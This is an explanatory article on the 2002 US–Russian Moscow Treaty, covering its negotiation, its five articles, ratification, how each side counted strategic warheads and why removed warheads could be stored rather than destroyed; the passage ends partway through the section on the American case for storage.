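# The 2002 Moscow Treaty: nuclear reductions without destroying warheads

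## What the 2002 treaty says and how it was negotiated

The Strategic Offensive Reductions Treaty (SORT) was an arms control agreement between the United States and Russia. Most people call it the Moscow Treaty because Presidents George W. Bush and Vladimir Putin signed it in Moscow on 24 May 2002. Each country promised to hold no more than 1,700 to 2,200 strategic nuclear warheads by the end of 2012. The treaty came into force on 1 June 2003, and New START replaced it on 5 February 2011. The Moscow Treaty was far shorter than earlier agreements of its kind, and it let each government decide what to do with the warheads it took out of service.

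### Warheads, missiles and START I

A strategic warhead is a nuclear explosive meant for long-range delivery. Its delivery vehicle may be a land-based intercontinental ballistic missile, a submarine-launched missile or a heavy bomber. A missile also needs a launcher, which may be a silo, a submarine tube or a mobile platform on a road. A crew can remove a warhead from its missile and store it in a bunker, leaving the missile in the silo, and the warhead can later be put back. Specialists call removing the warhead downloading and putting it back uploading.

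Many missiles carry several warheads. Russia's SS-18 and the American Peacekeeper (also called the MX) each carried ten, and the US Navy's Trident could carry eight. Land-based missiles of this sort worried analysts because one or two attacking warheads could destroy all ten on a missile in its silo. A government with much of its force on such missiles might therefore feel pressure to fire first in a crisis.

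START I, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1991, was still in force in 2002. It limited each side to 6,000 "attributed" warheads. The parties assigned a fixed number of warheads to each type of missile and bomber and multiplied it by the number of missiles or bombers of that type, instead of counting the warheads themselves. In July 2009, for example, Russia's 104 SS-18 missiles counted as ten warheads each, or 1,040 in total, regardless of how many they carried. An American bomber with cruise missiles counted as ten warheads but could carry twenty. The United States could therefore deploy around 7,100 warheads within the limit of 6,000, according to Woolf (2011), in *Nuclear Arms Control*, a study for the Congressional Research Service.

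A country that wanted a lower count under START I could remove warheads from a type of missile and declare a smaller number for it, or it could eliminate launchers by procedures the treaty laid down in detail. Elimination meant blowing up or excavating a silo, cutting the launch tubes out of a submarine, or taking the wings and tail off a bomber. The parties verified these steps through inspections and regular exchanges of data.

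The next treaty in the series, START II, never took effect. Bush's father and Boris Yeltsin signed it in 1993. It would have limited each side to 3,500 warheads and banned land-based missiles carrying more than one. The US Senate approved it in 1996. The Duma, the lower house of Russia's parliament, approved it only in 2000, on the condition that it would not enter into force until the United States approved several 1997 agreements connected with the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, the 1972 pact that limited defences against missiles. The Clinton administration never sent those agreements to the Senate, partly because it feared that the Senate would reject them. The United States left the ABM Treaty on 13 June 2002, and a day later Russia announced that it no longer considered itself bound by START II.

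The United States and Russia blamed each other for START II's failure to take effect. Secretary of State Colin Powell reported to President Bush that Russia had set unacceptable conditions. Russia's Foreign Ministry complained that the United States had refused to ratify the treaty. This was partly right, because the Senate had approved START II but had never voted on the agreements that Russia wanted alongside it.

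### From a handshake to a treaty

Bush took this history as a reason to stop negotiating treaties. He came into office with "a powerful bias" against legally binding agreements on the nuclear balance, according to the Arms Control Association's *Unfinished Business*, and saw the START process as Cold War baggage. In a speech on 1 May 2001 he called for a new framework with Russia that would cover both missile defence and cuts in offensive weapons. Bush and Putin met in Genoa that July and agreed to begin consultations on "the interrelated subjects of offensive and defensive systems." Russia wanted a formal treaty limiting each side to 1,500 warheads, while the Bush administration wanted each country to set its own numbers. It would not name an American number until the Defense Department finished reviewing US nuclear forces.

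The review ended in November 2001. On November 13, at a White House news conference with Putin, Bush announced that the United States would cut its "operationally deployed" strategic warheads to between 1,700 and 2,200 over ten years. The term roughly covers warheads on missiles in their launchers and weapons at bomber bases. Bush presented the cut as an American decision that needed nothing from Russia in return. According to the transcript, The American Presidency Project's *The President's News Conference With President Vladimir Putin of Russia* (2001), he said that a relationship built on trust "doesn't need endless hours of arms control discussions". He added that he had looked Putin in the eye and shaken his hand, and that if the two of them needed to "write it down on a piece of paper", he would be glad to do so.

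Putin thanked Bush and promised to try to respond in kind, but he also told reporters that Russia was ready to put everything "in a treaty form, including the issues of verification and control". Later that day, at the Russian embassy, he offered to cut Russia's strategic arms by at least a factor of three and disagreed with Bush's reasoning. The Arms Control Association's *Bush, Putin Pledge Nuclear Cuts; Implementation Unclear* contrasts Bush's remarks with Putin's statement that international relations were still far from resting "solely on trust, unfortunately", and that the two countries should therefore build on the treaties they had.

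Putin's second reply came a month later, on 13 December, the day the United States gave notice that it would withdraw from the ABM Treaty. Bush had told him by telephone on 8 November that the United States would either test missile defences in breach of the treaty, sharing information with Moscow, or withdraw from it if Russia objected. Meduza's *We speak of our friendship* (2026) recounts the call from transcripts that the National Security Archive, a research group in Washington, had obtained and published. Putin called the withdrawal a mistake but said it did not threaten Russia, and in the same statement asked for a legal agreement on "drastic, irreversible, and verifiable reductions" to between 1,500 and 2,200 warheads each. Washington replied the same day that it would work with Russia to formalise the cuts, with suitable verification, but did not use the word "irreversible".

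Formal talks began in January 2002. According to Woolf, Russia first sought a binding treaty like START I, with a lower limit and similar rules for counting, elimination and inspection. When it emerged that the Pentagon planned to store many of the removed warheads, Russia asked that they be destroyed. It also wanted a written assurance that US missile defences would not undermine its deterrent. The United States had in mind an exchange of letters stating each government's intentions, and perhaps a joint declaration on openness.

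Bush's officials disagreed about how binding the result should be. Pentagon officials argued strongly against any legal limit, because they wanted the United States to be able to raise its forces as well as lower them when circumstances changed. Douglas Feith, the under secretary of defense for policy, told a Senate committee in February that it would be imprudent to "set in stone" the level and type of American nuclear capabilities. Powell wanted a binding agreement because Putin faced critics at home who thought him too accommodating towards the United States, and a treaty would help him answer them. Early that month Powell told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that the outcome would be legally binding. Bush had come to agree by 13 March, when he said that "there needs to be a document that outlives both of us."

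The form of the agreement was still undecided. Under American law a president can make a binding agreement as a treaty, which needs the consent of two-thirds of the Senate, or as an executive agreement that both houses of Congress approve by simple majority. Either would have had the same force in international law, but the choice mattered to senators because it affected their own power. On 15 March Joseph Biden, the Democrat who chaired the Foreign Relations Committee, and Jesse Helms, its senior Republican, wrote to Powell that there was "no constitutional alternative" to a treaty. *Bush Endorses Legally Binding Nuclear Arms Deal With Russia* (Bleek, 2002) reports their argument that every significant arms control agreement in three decades, except SALT I in 1972, had gone to the Senate as a treaty. Helms was a conservative and skeptical of arms control, so the White House could not dismiss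 the letter as a Democratic complaint. An administration official later acknowledged that the letter had helped to change the US position.

Talks on the substance moved more slowly. On 2 April the two presidents spoke for a quarter of an hour, beginning with a trade dispute over American chicken. The White House's *Memorandum of Telephone Conversation* (2002) records Putin mentioning new Russian proposals, which Powell and the Russian foreign minister were to discuss the following week. Bush answered that they had "a document that is bracketed", meaning that the sides still disputed the wording in brackets. "We just have to work out the language," he added. This understated the problem, because the brackets covered most of what Russia cared about.

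The hardest dispute was over how to count warheads. Russia proposed to count each missile and bomber as carrying the most warheads it could hold, so that the only way to lower the total would be to destroy delivery vehicles. The United States proposed to count only the warheads actually deployed. It could hardly have accepted the Russian rule, since the missiles, submarines and bombers that the Pentagon meant to keep would have counted as far more than 2,200 warheads. In late April, after John Bolton for the United States and Georgy Mamedov for Russia led a round of talks in Moscow, officials on both sides warned that there might be no agreement in time for the summit. An American official told Bleek that the Russians had made having a treaty "a matter of principle" (Bleek 2002, *U.S. and Russia at Odds Over Strategic Reductions Agreement*).

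Russia got a treaty by giving way on its other demands. In early May it apparently accepted that the text would contain neither START counting rules nor any requirement to eliminate anything. Bush announced on 13 May that the two countries had agreed on a treaty, and he and Putin signed it in the Kremlin on 24 May. Bush said the treaty "liquidates the Cold War legacy of nuclear hostility". Putin called it a "serious move ahead" and noted that the two sides still had differences to resolve.

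### The five articles

The Moscow Treaty has fewer than 500 words, while START I runs to several hundred pages (Bleek, 2002, *U.S., Russia Sign Treaty Cutting Deployed Nuclear Forces*).

The two sides had to negotiate even the treaty's title. The English title refers to "Strategic Offensive Reductions", which is not quite grammatical because it does not name what the parties are reducing. The obvious word was "arms", but American negotiators reportedly kept it out because in START I the reduction of "arms" had meant the elimination of missiles, launchers and bombers, and they did not want to suggest that this treaty required the same. The administration gave the Senate a milder explanation, that "strategic offensive arms" traditionally meant delivery vehicles and launchers, while the new treaty dealt with warheads. Russian grammar requires a noun there, so the Russian title refers to reducing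 strategic offensive "potentials", a word that a Russian reader could take to include missiles and stored warheads. Both texts are equally authentic, and the US government maintained that they mean the same.

Article I contains the treaty's only limit. Each party undertakes to "reduce and limit strategic nuclear warheads" so that its total does not exceed 1,700–2,200 by 31 December 2012. The article does not define a strategic nuclear warhead, but refers to statements Bush made on 13 November 2001 and Putin made on 13 November and 13 December. Bush had spoken of operationally deployed warheads and Putin had not, so, as Woolf reads it, each country could apply its own definition. Russia had asked for a single number instead of a range, and in practice only the upper figure of 2,200 was binding. The article also leaves each party to "determine for itself the composition and structure" of its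 forces.

In Article II the parties agree that START I, which the text calls "the START Treaty", remains in force according to its terms. The two treaties therefore operated at the same time with different counting rules, and START I inspections continued until that treaty expired in December 2009.

Article III sets up a Bilateral Implementation Commission to meet at least twice a year. It gives the commission no agenda or powers and does not specify how senior its members should be. An administration official told Bleek that earlier treaties had included such details because the two countries were adversaries then.

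Article IV covers ratification, duration and withdrawal. The treaty lasts until 31 December 2012, which is also the deadline for the reductions, unless the parties extend it or replace it sooner. Either party can withdraw on three months' written notice without giving a reason. START I required six months' notice, and the withdrawing country had to cite extraordinary events that had jeopardised its supreme interests. The United States had also wanted the right to exceed the limit temporarily, on 45 days' notice, without withdrawing. Article V provides for registration of the treaty with the United Nations.

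A reader who knew START I would look for a good deal that is not there. Besides the definitions, the missing parts include:

- rules for counting warheads
- sublimits, such as START I's separate caps on warheads on ballistic missiles and on mobile land-based missiles
- interim ceilings or a timetable, so that before the last day of 2012 each country could keep as many warheads as START I allowed
- procedures for eliminating launchers or delivery vehicles, or for dismantling warheads
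- inspections and data exchanges of the treaty's own
- a procedure for amendment

The administration defended the gaps as a virtue. Bush told the Senate that there was no longer any need "to narrowly regulate every step we each take", as treaties between enemies had done. American negotiators suggested extra openness measures, including site visits and possibly counts of stored warheads, but the two sides could not agree on which to adopt and put the matter off. Russia wanted a formal inspection system, while the United States preferred looser cooperation. The treaty therefore lacked inspections partly by choice and partly because negotiators ran out of time before a summit with a fixed date.

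### Ratification

Bush sent the treaty to the Senate on 20 June 2002, where it met little opposition. Republicans liked that it left the make-up of US forces unrestricted, and Democrats liked that it continued arms control under a president who had seemed ready to abandon it. In February 2003 the Foreign Relations Committee voted 19 to 0 for a resolution of ratification, adding a requirement that the president report to Congress every year on progress towards the limit.

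In the Senate debate on 6 March, Carl Levin, a Democrat from Michigan, called the treaty "a modest but a positive step". He was glad to have a treaty because unilateral steps do not bind future administrations, which can easily change them (Congressional Record, 2003). He also noted that, contrary to newspaper reports, neither side had to eliminate a single warhead. Levin proposed an amendment requiring the president to give the Senate 60 days' notice before withdrawing from the treaty or extending it, which failed by 44 votes to 50. A second amendment, requiring yearly reports from the intelligence agencies on how well they could monitor Russia's compliance, failed by 45 to 50. Richard Lugar, the Republican who now chaired the committee, had asked senators to leave the text alone so that both parliaments could act quickly. The Senate then approved the treaty by 95 votes to 0.

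The Duma was due to vote in March, but on the 18th it postponed the vote in protest at the American decision to invade Iraq. The same day, in a call that Meduza also describes, Putin assured Bush that their relationship would survive the war and reminded him of an invitation to St Petersburg in May. The Duma approved the treaty on 14 May by 294 votes to 134, over the objections of the Communist leader, who considered it a betrayal of Russian interests. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's reference page *Strategic Offensive Reductions Treaty (SORT)*, the Russian law named two situations in which Russia should consider withdrawing: a significant build-up of strategic forces by other countries, or a missile defence that could make Russia's arsenal less effective. On 1 June the presidents exchanged the instruments of ratification in St Petersburg, and the treaty took effect immediately.

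The Moscow Treaty did not last its full term. In 2010 the two countries signed New START, which replaced it on 5 February 2011, when the new treaty came into force. This was almost 23 months before the deadline for meeting the limit in Article I, so that limit never fell due under the Moscow Treaty.

### What each side won

Woolf sums up the bargain as American in content and Russian in form, and the record supports this. Apart from whether to have a treaty at all, every question the two sides disagreed on in January 2002 was either settled on American terms or postponed. The United States accepted no limit on launchers, stored warheads or missile defences. The number in Article I was the one Bush had announced six months earlier, and he told the Senate that he would have made the cuts without Russia. Once it was clear that the text would not disturb American plans, the Bush administration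 had little reason to resist a treaty, which satisfied the senators and did Putin a favour after his help in the war in Afghanistan.

Russia benefited from having the limits in a binding treaty. It was going to lose warheads anyway because it could not afford to replace its ageing missiles and submarines, and a binding limit gave it some assurance that American forces would also come down and stay down after Bush left office. Russian officials also valued being seen to negotiate as an equal with a country whose economy and conventional forces were far stronger than their own.

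The terms also partly favoured Russia. With START II abandoned, it could keep its old SS-18s and put several warheads on each new missile, which is far cheaper than building one missile per warhead. American negotiators had regarded the ban on such missiles as a great prize in the 1990s, but now gave it up. On missile defence, Russia got only a reference in the treaty's preamble to the Genoa statement, which had mentioned "interrelated" offensive and defensive systems. Russian officials cited this as proof that the treaty linked offence and defence, while the administration told the Senate that the preamble restricted no defensive programme.

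The treaty text contained nothing about stored warheads that Russia could cite. General Yuri Baluyevskiy, first deputy chief of the Russian General Staff, said after the signing that the question was still open and that the new commission could take it up. The United States never agreed to that, and the commission never discussed the question.

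## Which warheads counted toward the limit

Article I leaves "strategic nuclear warheads" undefined and refers to statements by Bush, who spoke of operationally deployed warheads, and Putin, who did not. In a commentary sent to the Senate with the *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Russian Federation* (2002), the Bush administration concluded that the two countries "need not implement their reductions in an identical manner". The figure of 2,200 therefore means little unless one knows what each government was counting, and only the American government explained this.

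### The American definition

Whether a warhead counted toward the limit depended on where it was. Powell gave this definition in his letter submitting the treaty, and American negotiators had already described it to the Russians during the talks. General Richard Myers, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, described the exclusions to the Senate Armed Services Committee in July 2002, in a statement published as *Top U.S. Military Official Highlights Moscow Treaty Benefits* (2002).

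| Where the warhead was | Did the United States count it? |
|---|---|
| On a land-based missile in its launcher | Yes |
| On a submarine-launched missile in its tube aboard a submarine | Yes |
| On a heavy bomber | Yes |
| In a weapons storage area at a heavy bomber base | Yes, apart from a small number of spares |
| Taken off a land-based or submarine-launched missile | No |
| Assigned to a submarine in overhaul, or to another system out of action for maintenance | No |
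| Left over from the deactivated Peacekeeper missiles | No |

Warheads in storage areas at missile and submarine bases did not count either. Hans Kristensen, who tracks nuclear arsenals for the Federation of American Scientists, estimated that this excluded hundreds of warheads (Kristensen (2009), in *United States Reaches Moscow Treaty Warhead Limit Early*). The formal unit for missiles was the reentry vehicle, the shell that protects a warhead as it falls back through the atmosphere. Only nuclear reentry vehicles counted, so a Trident missile fitted with conventional warheads would have added nothing to the total.

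The definition follows a distinction the Pentagon had already made in its planning, which J.D. Crouch, an assistant secretary of defense, explained in the Department of Defense's *Special Briefing on the Nuclear Posture Review* (2002). The operationally deployed force was for immediate and unexpected contingencies, and consisted of bombers and missiles available "in minutes, to days to a few weeks". A "responsive" capability would let the United States add to that force over weeks, months or years. The removed warheads belonged to the responsive capability because the Pentagon intended to keep them. A bomb in a bunker at a bomber base counted as deployed because a crew could load it within days. If the United States had counted only weapons already on the aircraft, a bomber force with its bombs stored nearby would have counted as having no warheads.

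### What Russia declared

Russia published neither a definition of which warheads counted nor a count of them. Putin's statements did not specify how Russia would make its cuts. During the negotiations, Russian officials suggested that they expected to eliminate or convert missiles, launchers and bombers, but they never committed to doing so. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *The New START Treaty* (2010), Russia rejected the American reading of Article I and gave no figure under the treaty because the two sides had not agreed on what to count.

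Kristensen estimated that Russia had about 2,700 operational strategic warheads in February 2009, and the Union of Concerned Scientists estimated 2,504 a year later. Both estimates used something like the American counting rule, which Russia did not accept. Russia also reported its forces under START I, and the State Department's summary, *START Aggregate Numbers of Strategic Offensive Arms* (2009), lists 3,909 attributed Russian warheads on 1 January 2009.

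All of these numbers are above 2,200. This did not violate the treaty because the limit never took effect, so nobody had to decide which number was the right one.

### How START I attributed warheads

START I worked from things the other side could see. Satellites can photograph a silo or a submarine but cannot look under a missile's nose cone, which is why the parties relied on attributed numbers. Article III, which the Federation of American Scientists reproduces in *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics*, gives the rules:

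- Each deployed launcher counted as holding a missile, even if a crew had taken the missile out and put nothing in its place.
- A missile of an existing type counted at its agreed number of warheads, and one of a new type at the largest number of reentry vehicles in any of its flight tests. If a missile in a test went through the motions of releasing a reentry vehicle without letting one go, that counted as a release.
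- A Soviet bomber equipped for long-range nuclear cruise missiles counted as eight warheads, against ten for an American one. Above 150 such American aircraft, or 180 Soviet ones, the parties counted the missiles each extra bomber could actually carry.
- Any other nuclear bomber counted as one warhead. An American B-2 could carry sixteen bombs and still counted as one.

START's counting method overstated the load on missiles and understated the load on bombers. Each party could lower the number attributed to its missiles by removing warheads, but only up to 1,250 in total and four from any one missile. If it removed more than two from a missile, it also had to destroy the platform that held the reentry vehicles and fit a new one. A force that began at the limit of 6,000 and used the whole allowance would still have counted as 4,750 warheads, so the United States could have reached 2,200 under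 START rules only by eliminating many launchers.

### One force, several totals

Woolf compares the two counting methods in tables for the Congressional Research Service. The first column below gives the American force as counted under START I in July 2009, and the second gives the force the Bush administration planned to count under the Moscow Treaty.

| | START I rules | Moscow Treaty, American rule |
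|---|---|---|
| Land-based missiles | 1,600 | 450–500 |
| Submarine-launched missiles | 3,264 | 1,056–1,152 |
| Bombers | 1,052 | 500–850 |
| Total | 5,916 | at most 2,200 |

The upper ends of the ranges in the second column add up to 2,502, which is over the treaty limit, so the Pentagon could not have the maximum in every row. Adding a weapon at a bomber base might have required removing a warhead from a missile elsewhere.

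Part of the gap between the columns comes from launchers that no longer held ballistic missiles. The 1,600 warheads in the first row include 400 for fifty Peacekeeper missiles, at eight each, although the Air Force had finished deactivating those missiles in 2005. It had kept the silos, and an empty silo counted as full. The Navy had likewise converted four Trident submarines to carry conventional cruise missiles without removing their launch tubes. The submarine total of 3,264 matches a count of 336 tubes at eight warheads and 96 at six. Ninety-six tubes make four submarines, almost certainly the converted ones, which would account for 576 warheads in the START total.

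START's attribution rules could raise a country's total while its deployed force shrank. Between January and July 2009 the American START total rose from 5,576 to 5,916, as warheads attributed to missiles rose by 350 and those attributed to bombers fell by ten. In January the United States had listed its fifty empty Peacekeeper silos as Minuteman silos, which counted as one warhead each. In July it listed them as Peacekeeper silos again, which counted as eight each, and this accounts for all 350 added missile warheads. The number of warheads actually deployed fell from 2,203 in February to 2,126 in May, according to State Department figures reported by Kristensen (2009) in *State Department Confirms FAS Warhead Estimate*.

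The choice of counting rule also affects which country appears to have more warheads. Under START I's rule, the United States had 5,916 warheads in July 2009 and Russia had 3,897. When the Union of Concerned Scientists applied the American rule to both, the United States had 2,202 and Russia about 2,504. The order reverses because American missiles had many empty warhead slots, while Russia had fewer missiles and loaded them more fully. Under New START, which counts the actual warheads on missiles but only one for each bomber, the totals are nearly equal, at about 1,762 for the United States and 1,741 for Russia.

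Woolf gives another American total, of nearly 4,000, which counts the weapons that the planned force could have carried on the systems the American rule left out: the four converted submarines, the two in overhaul at any given time, and the bombers assigned to conventional units. The whole force could probably hold more. The fourteen remaining Trident submarines at eight warheads per missile and 450 Minuteman missiles at three come to 4,038, not counting bombers.

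### The Trident submarines, step by step

The submarines show most clearly where the warheads drop out of the count. The planned force had fourteen Trident submarines with 24 missiles each.

1. Fourteen submarines with 24 missiles each make 336 missiles.
2. Two submarines are in overhaul at any time, and the United States did not count them. That removes 48 missiles and leaves 288.
3. The missiles on the other twelve carried about four warheads each on average. The count is 288 × 4 = 1,152, which is the top of Woolf's range.
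4. START I attributed eight warheads to each of these missiles. At eight, the same 288 missiles would carry 2,304.
5. With the two submarines back from overhaul, all 336 missiles at eight warheads would carry 2,688.

The American count therefore covers three-sevenths of the warhead places that START I attributed to these submarines. Of the 1,536 places it leaves out, 384 are on the two submarines in overhaul and 1,152 are empty places on missiles at sea or ready to go to sea. Partial loading lowers the count three times as much as the overhaul rule, which tends to draw more attention because it sounds like a trick. The overhaul rule is easier to defend because a submarine in dry dock cannot fire missiles, although the submarines rotate through overhaul and all fourteen belong to the force.

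Eight warheads per missile is a convention. The Union of Concerned Scientists puts the Trident missile's capacity at twelve, which would raise the last figure to 4,032. Loading one more warhead on each of the 288 counted missiles would add 288 to the American total and put a force at 2,200 well over the limit.

### Missiles, bombers and bunkers

A Minuteman III missile can carry three warheads. By 2010 most carried one and about fifty carried two, so 450 missiles counted as roughly 500 warheads out of a possible 1,350. The American rule did not count the empty places or the warheads removed from them. The count is hard to verify because a missile looks the same from outside whether it holds one warhead or three. Still, it seems perverse to define a missile as three warheads when it can deliver only one.

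Bombers are harder to classify. The United States counted their weapons, not the aircraft, so the number of bombers did not affect its warhead total. In 2006 the administration wanted to reduce the B-52 fleet to 56, but Congress required it to keep 76. Woolf's estimate of about 500 countable cruise missiles was the same for both fleet sizes. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists, the Air Force had 206 long-range bombers able to carry nuclear weapons and declared that only 60 were for nuclear missions. It assigned many of the others to conventional units day to day but left them able to deliver nuclear weapons, because removing that ability would have been costly and might have limited their conventional use.

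US Strategic Command, which is responsible for American nuclear forces, took the B-1 bomber off nuclear missions in October 1997, and the Air Force described it in 1998 as "a conventional-only platform". But Kristensen's *The Unruly Hedge* reports, from documents released under the Freedom of Information Act, that by October 1998 the Air Force also had a secret plan to return the B-1 to nuclear missions within six months if necessary, with spare bombs set aside. The fleet of 91 counted as 91 warheads under START I. It would have counted as nearly 1,500 under START II's rule of sixteen bombs per aircraft, so the negotiators arranged an exemption. It counted as zero under the American reading of the Moscow Treaty, so long as its bombs stayed away from bomber bases. Zero was a fairer figure by then than it would have been in 1998, since the Pentagon's 2002 review dropped the requirement for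 the B-1 to keep a nuclear capability.

The American rule treated stored warheads differently depending on the type of weapon and where it was stored. A cruise missile in storage at a bomber base counted, but a spare warhead for a land-based missile in the same bunker did not. A Trident warhead in storage at a submarine base did not count either, even with a submarine docked nearby. The Pentagon could defend the difference by pointing out that bombers normally drew their weapons from storage, while submarines normally went to sea with theirs aboard. The rule also let the United States lower its count by flying bombs to another site. Kristensen's 2009 article includes a photograph of crews unloading B83 bombs from a transport aircraft for storage, in preparation for meeting the limit.

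### Ready now and ready soon

The administration argued that its rule counted real weapons. Myers told the senators that under START I, the United States might remove a warhead and still have to count a "notional" one in its place. Counting actual loads also let the United States cut warheads without scrapping the submarines and bombers that carried them, and Myers cited the value of conventional bombers in Afghanistan. The American rule was stricter than START I in one respect, because it counted each of a B-2's bombs separately if they were at a bomber base.

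Critics objected that the count left out warheads the United States could soon put back. *Faking Nuclear Restraint*, by the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group that also studied nuclear forces, called the deployed weapons "the visible portion of a huge, hidden arsenal" and warned that the administration would keep the potential to deploy as many as 15,000. That number overstates what could soon be ready, because it rests on a stockpile that included weapon components as well as intact weapons, and a warhead without a place on a missile or bomber is not a short-term threat. The Acronym Institute, a British disarmament group, made a stronger argument by pointing to the empty places on American missiles, which Russia could not match because it had to scrap so many of its own missiles for lack of money. The Trident example alone includes more than a thousand such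 places, and the United States was keeping warheads to fill them.

In November 2001, Condoleezza Rice, Bush's national security adviser, explained that when Bush spoke of "reducing and destroying" warheads, he meant keeping them away from the places where crews could deploy them. "In that sense, their capability will not be accessible to the United States," she said. Crouch undercut her in a briefing two months later, when he described the removed warheads as part of a force meant to be accessible, if slowly. How quickly they could be returned to service matters a great deal to whether the cuts were reversible, but the Pentagon plainly did not regard those warheads as gone.

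The American count was a fair measure of what the United States could fire within a few weeks, but it was misleading when the administration used it to describe how far the arsenal had shrunk. Myers spoke of "almost a two-thirds cut in our strategic arsenal", comparing about 6,000 warheads under START I with 2,200 under the new rule. Part of that reduction was real, since the Air Force retired the Peacekeeper and crews removed warheads from other missiles. Part of it came from the change of rule, which lowered the count for the two submarines in overhaul from 384 warheads to zero without any change to their missiles.

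## Why removed warheads could be stored instead of destroyed

The Moscow Treaty did not require the Pentagon to destroy the warheads it took out of service, so the Pentagon could plan to keep them. Critics called this a retreat from earlier arms control. The Bush administration answered that no earlier treaty had required either country to destroy warheads. Both claims were true because they referred to different obligations.

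### Removal, elimination and dismantlement

A treaty can require a country to remove a warhead from service, to eliminate the launcher or delivery vehicle that carried it, or to dismantle the warhead itself. Removal leaves both the warhead and its carrier intact. Elimination destroys or converts the carrier, leaving one fewer that could carry an intact warhead. Dismantlement takes the warhead apart, so nobody can use it without rebuilding it. Politicians tend to call all three "reductions". The treaties before 2002 required removal and elimination but never dismantlement.

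The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 went furthest, giving the United States and the Soviet Union three years to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, along with the launchers and support equipment, according to the U.S. State Department's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty (INF Treaty)*. But before a missile reached the site where it would be destroyed, its owner could remove the nuclear device and the guidance system, so both countries were free to keep the warheads.

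START I mainly controlled launchers. Under Article VII of the *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics*, a launcher counted against the limits until its owner had converted or eliminated it by agreed procedures, which the other side could check by satellite and inspection. In the Senate Foreign Relations Committee hearings printed as *Treaty on Strategic Offensive Reduction* (2002), Republican senator Richard Lugar said that he and Sam Nunn, a former Democratic senator, had recently watched a crew blow up an empty SS-18 silo at Kartaly in Russia. The pieces were still there, he said, because START I required the Russians to leave them where American satellites could see them. For mobile missiles, which have no silos, crews had to crush, flatten, cut in two or explode the motor casings and nozzles.

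START I let a country lower its warhead count by removing warheads from missiles, within the limits described earlier, except on heavy missiles such as the SS-18. Russia could reduce the count for those only by eliminating silos. The treaty also banned systems for reloading launchers quickly.

START II would have continued in the same way. Woolf notes that Russia would have had to eliminate every SS-18, while the United States planned to eliminate four Trident submarines and its fifty Peacekeepers, and to remove warheads from its other missiles.

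| Treaty | Removing warheads from service | Eliminating launchers or delivery vehicles | Dismantling warheads |
|---|---|---|---|
| INF (1987) | All warheads on the banned missiles | All the banned missiles and their launchers | Not required |
| START I (1991) | Down to 6,000 attributed warheads | Required, with limited downloading as an alternative | Not required |
| START II (1993, never in force) | Down to 3,500 | Required, including every SS-18 | Not required |
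| Moscow Treaty (2002) | Down to 2,200 | Not required | Not required |

After 2002, a country that wanted to take a launcher off its START I count still had to follow that treaty's elimination procedures. But the United States and Russia had both reached the treaty's final limits by December 2001, so it no longer required them to eliminate anything.

### Powell and Biden on 9 July 2002

Powell, the first witness at the committee's hearings, told the senators that the treaty did not eliminate warheads and that INF, START I and START II had not done so either. He said that accounting for warheads and disposing of them was extremely complex. Earlier negotiators had spent far longer in talks without solving the problem, and the administration had not tried to solve it.

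Biden agreed that earlier treaties had not required countries to destroy warheads, but said the new treaty was still very different because the earlier ones had "required the launch vehicles to be destroyed." If a country took a missile out of its silo, removed the warhead and crushed the missile, it could not quickly put the warhead back on anything. Under the Moscow Treaty the launcher stayed where it was and the warhead went into storage, so a crew could "rapidly marry them up again". Biden also recalled that Bolton, who was at the hearing with Powell, had once testified along with his friends against the older kind of treaty because the Russians might hide their removed warheads in garages and barns.

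Powell said the United States was converting some submarines and retiring some missiles, so those systems were "not really that reloadable". He also said Russia had every reason to get rid of launchers it could not afford to maintain. He recalled worrying in the early 1990s about a large park of Soviet tanks east of the Urals, until he realised from watching it every few weeks that he was looking at "the biggest junkyard in the world".

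The junkyard argument is fair for Russia, whose missiles were ageing faster than it could replace them, but it does not answer Biden's complaint about the United States. The Air Force kept the silos of the retired Peacekeepers, and the Navy left the launch tubes in its converted submarines. Powell wrote that retiring these systems would account for about 1,100 warheads by 2007. The rest of the American cut would come from taking warheads off missiles and moving weapons away from bomber bases, with the missiles and bombers left in service.

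Biden then asked whether the treaty omitted the destruction of launchers because of resistance in Washington. Powell said no, and explained that each side wanted the flexibility to arrange its forces as it liked. But in his written answers to the same committee, he said that Russia had proposed to make the reductions by eliminating launchers, and that the United States had made clear that this was "completely incompatible with our needs". The written answers are more specific and agree with Woolf's account of the talks, so the omission was an American choice.

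Powell opposed replacing the bombers' weapon-dispensing equipment because the bombers also had conventional missions and the work would probably have cost billions of dollars. The committee also asked about a milder measure for missiles, in which each missile that had lost warheads would receive a new platform with room only for those that remained, as START I had sometimes required. Powell replied that the United States had no plans to reload its missiles but that the new platforms would add unnecessary cost and "restrict flexibility". The missiles had no conventional mission that could explain this refusal, and the administration wanted to be able to put the warheads back.

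When Powell pointed out that START and INF had not verified warheads either, John Kerry, a Democrat from Massachusetts, answered that the Moscow Treaty "should not be measured by what we did not achieve in START" but by what the country needed to achieve now. Powell replied that START had left warheads out because dealing with them was too difficult, and that the new treaty would not deal with them either.

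### The plan from Helsinki

Powell's list of precedents left out a plan from five years earlier. In March 1997, Bill Clinton and Boris Yeltsin met in Helsinki and agreed on the outline of a START III treaty, which would have limited each side to between 2,000 and 2,500 deployed strategic warheads by the end of 2007. They also agreed to explore destroying warheads as part of that treaty, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Strategic Offensive Reductions Treaty (SORT) At a Glance*. The negotiations broke down, and the two countries never signed a START III.

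The Moscow Treaty set roughly the warhead limit that Clinton and Yeltsin had planned, though the United States counted its warheads more loosely. It dropped the rest of their plan. When the committee asked what had happened to the limits on tactical weapons, Powell replied that the new treaty started "from a different premise" and that Bush wanted quick cuts and shorter negotiations.

The Helsinki summit weakens the argument that the administration was simply following custom, because the custom was already under review. It is much weaker evidence that the two sides could have agreed on a rule on dismantlement. An agreement to explore a subject does not commit anyone to a result, and Powell wrote that Russia later resisted taking any steps on the early deactivation it had accepted at the same summit.

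### The American case for storage

Powell's best argument was that Russia was still making new warheads, while the United States had no capacity to make them, which he called "a capability all other nuclear powers have". If each country had dismantled a thousand warheads, Russia could have built replacements and the United States could not, so the same rule would have constrained the United States more.

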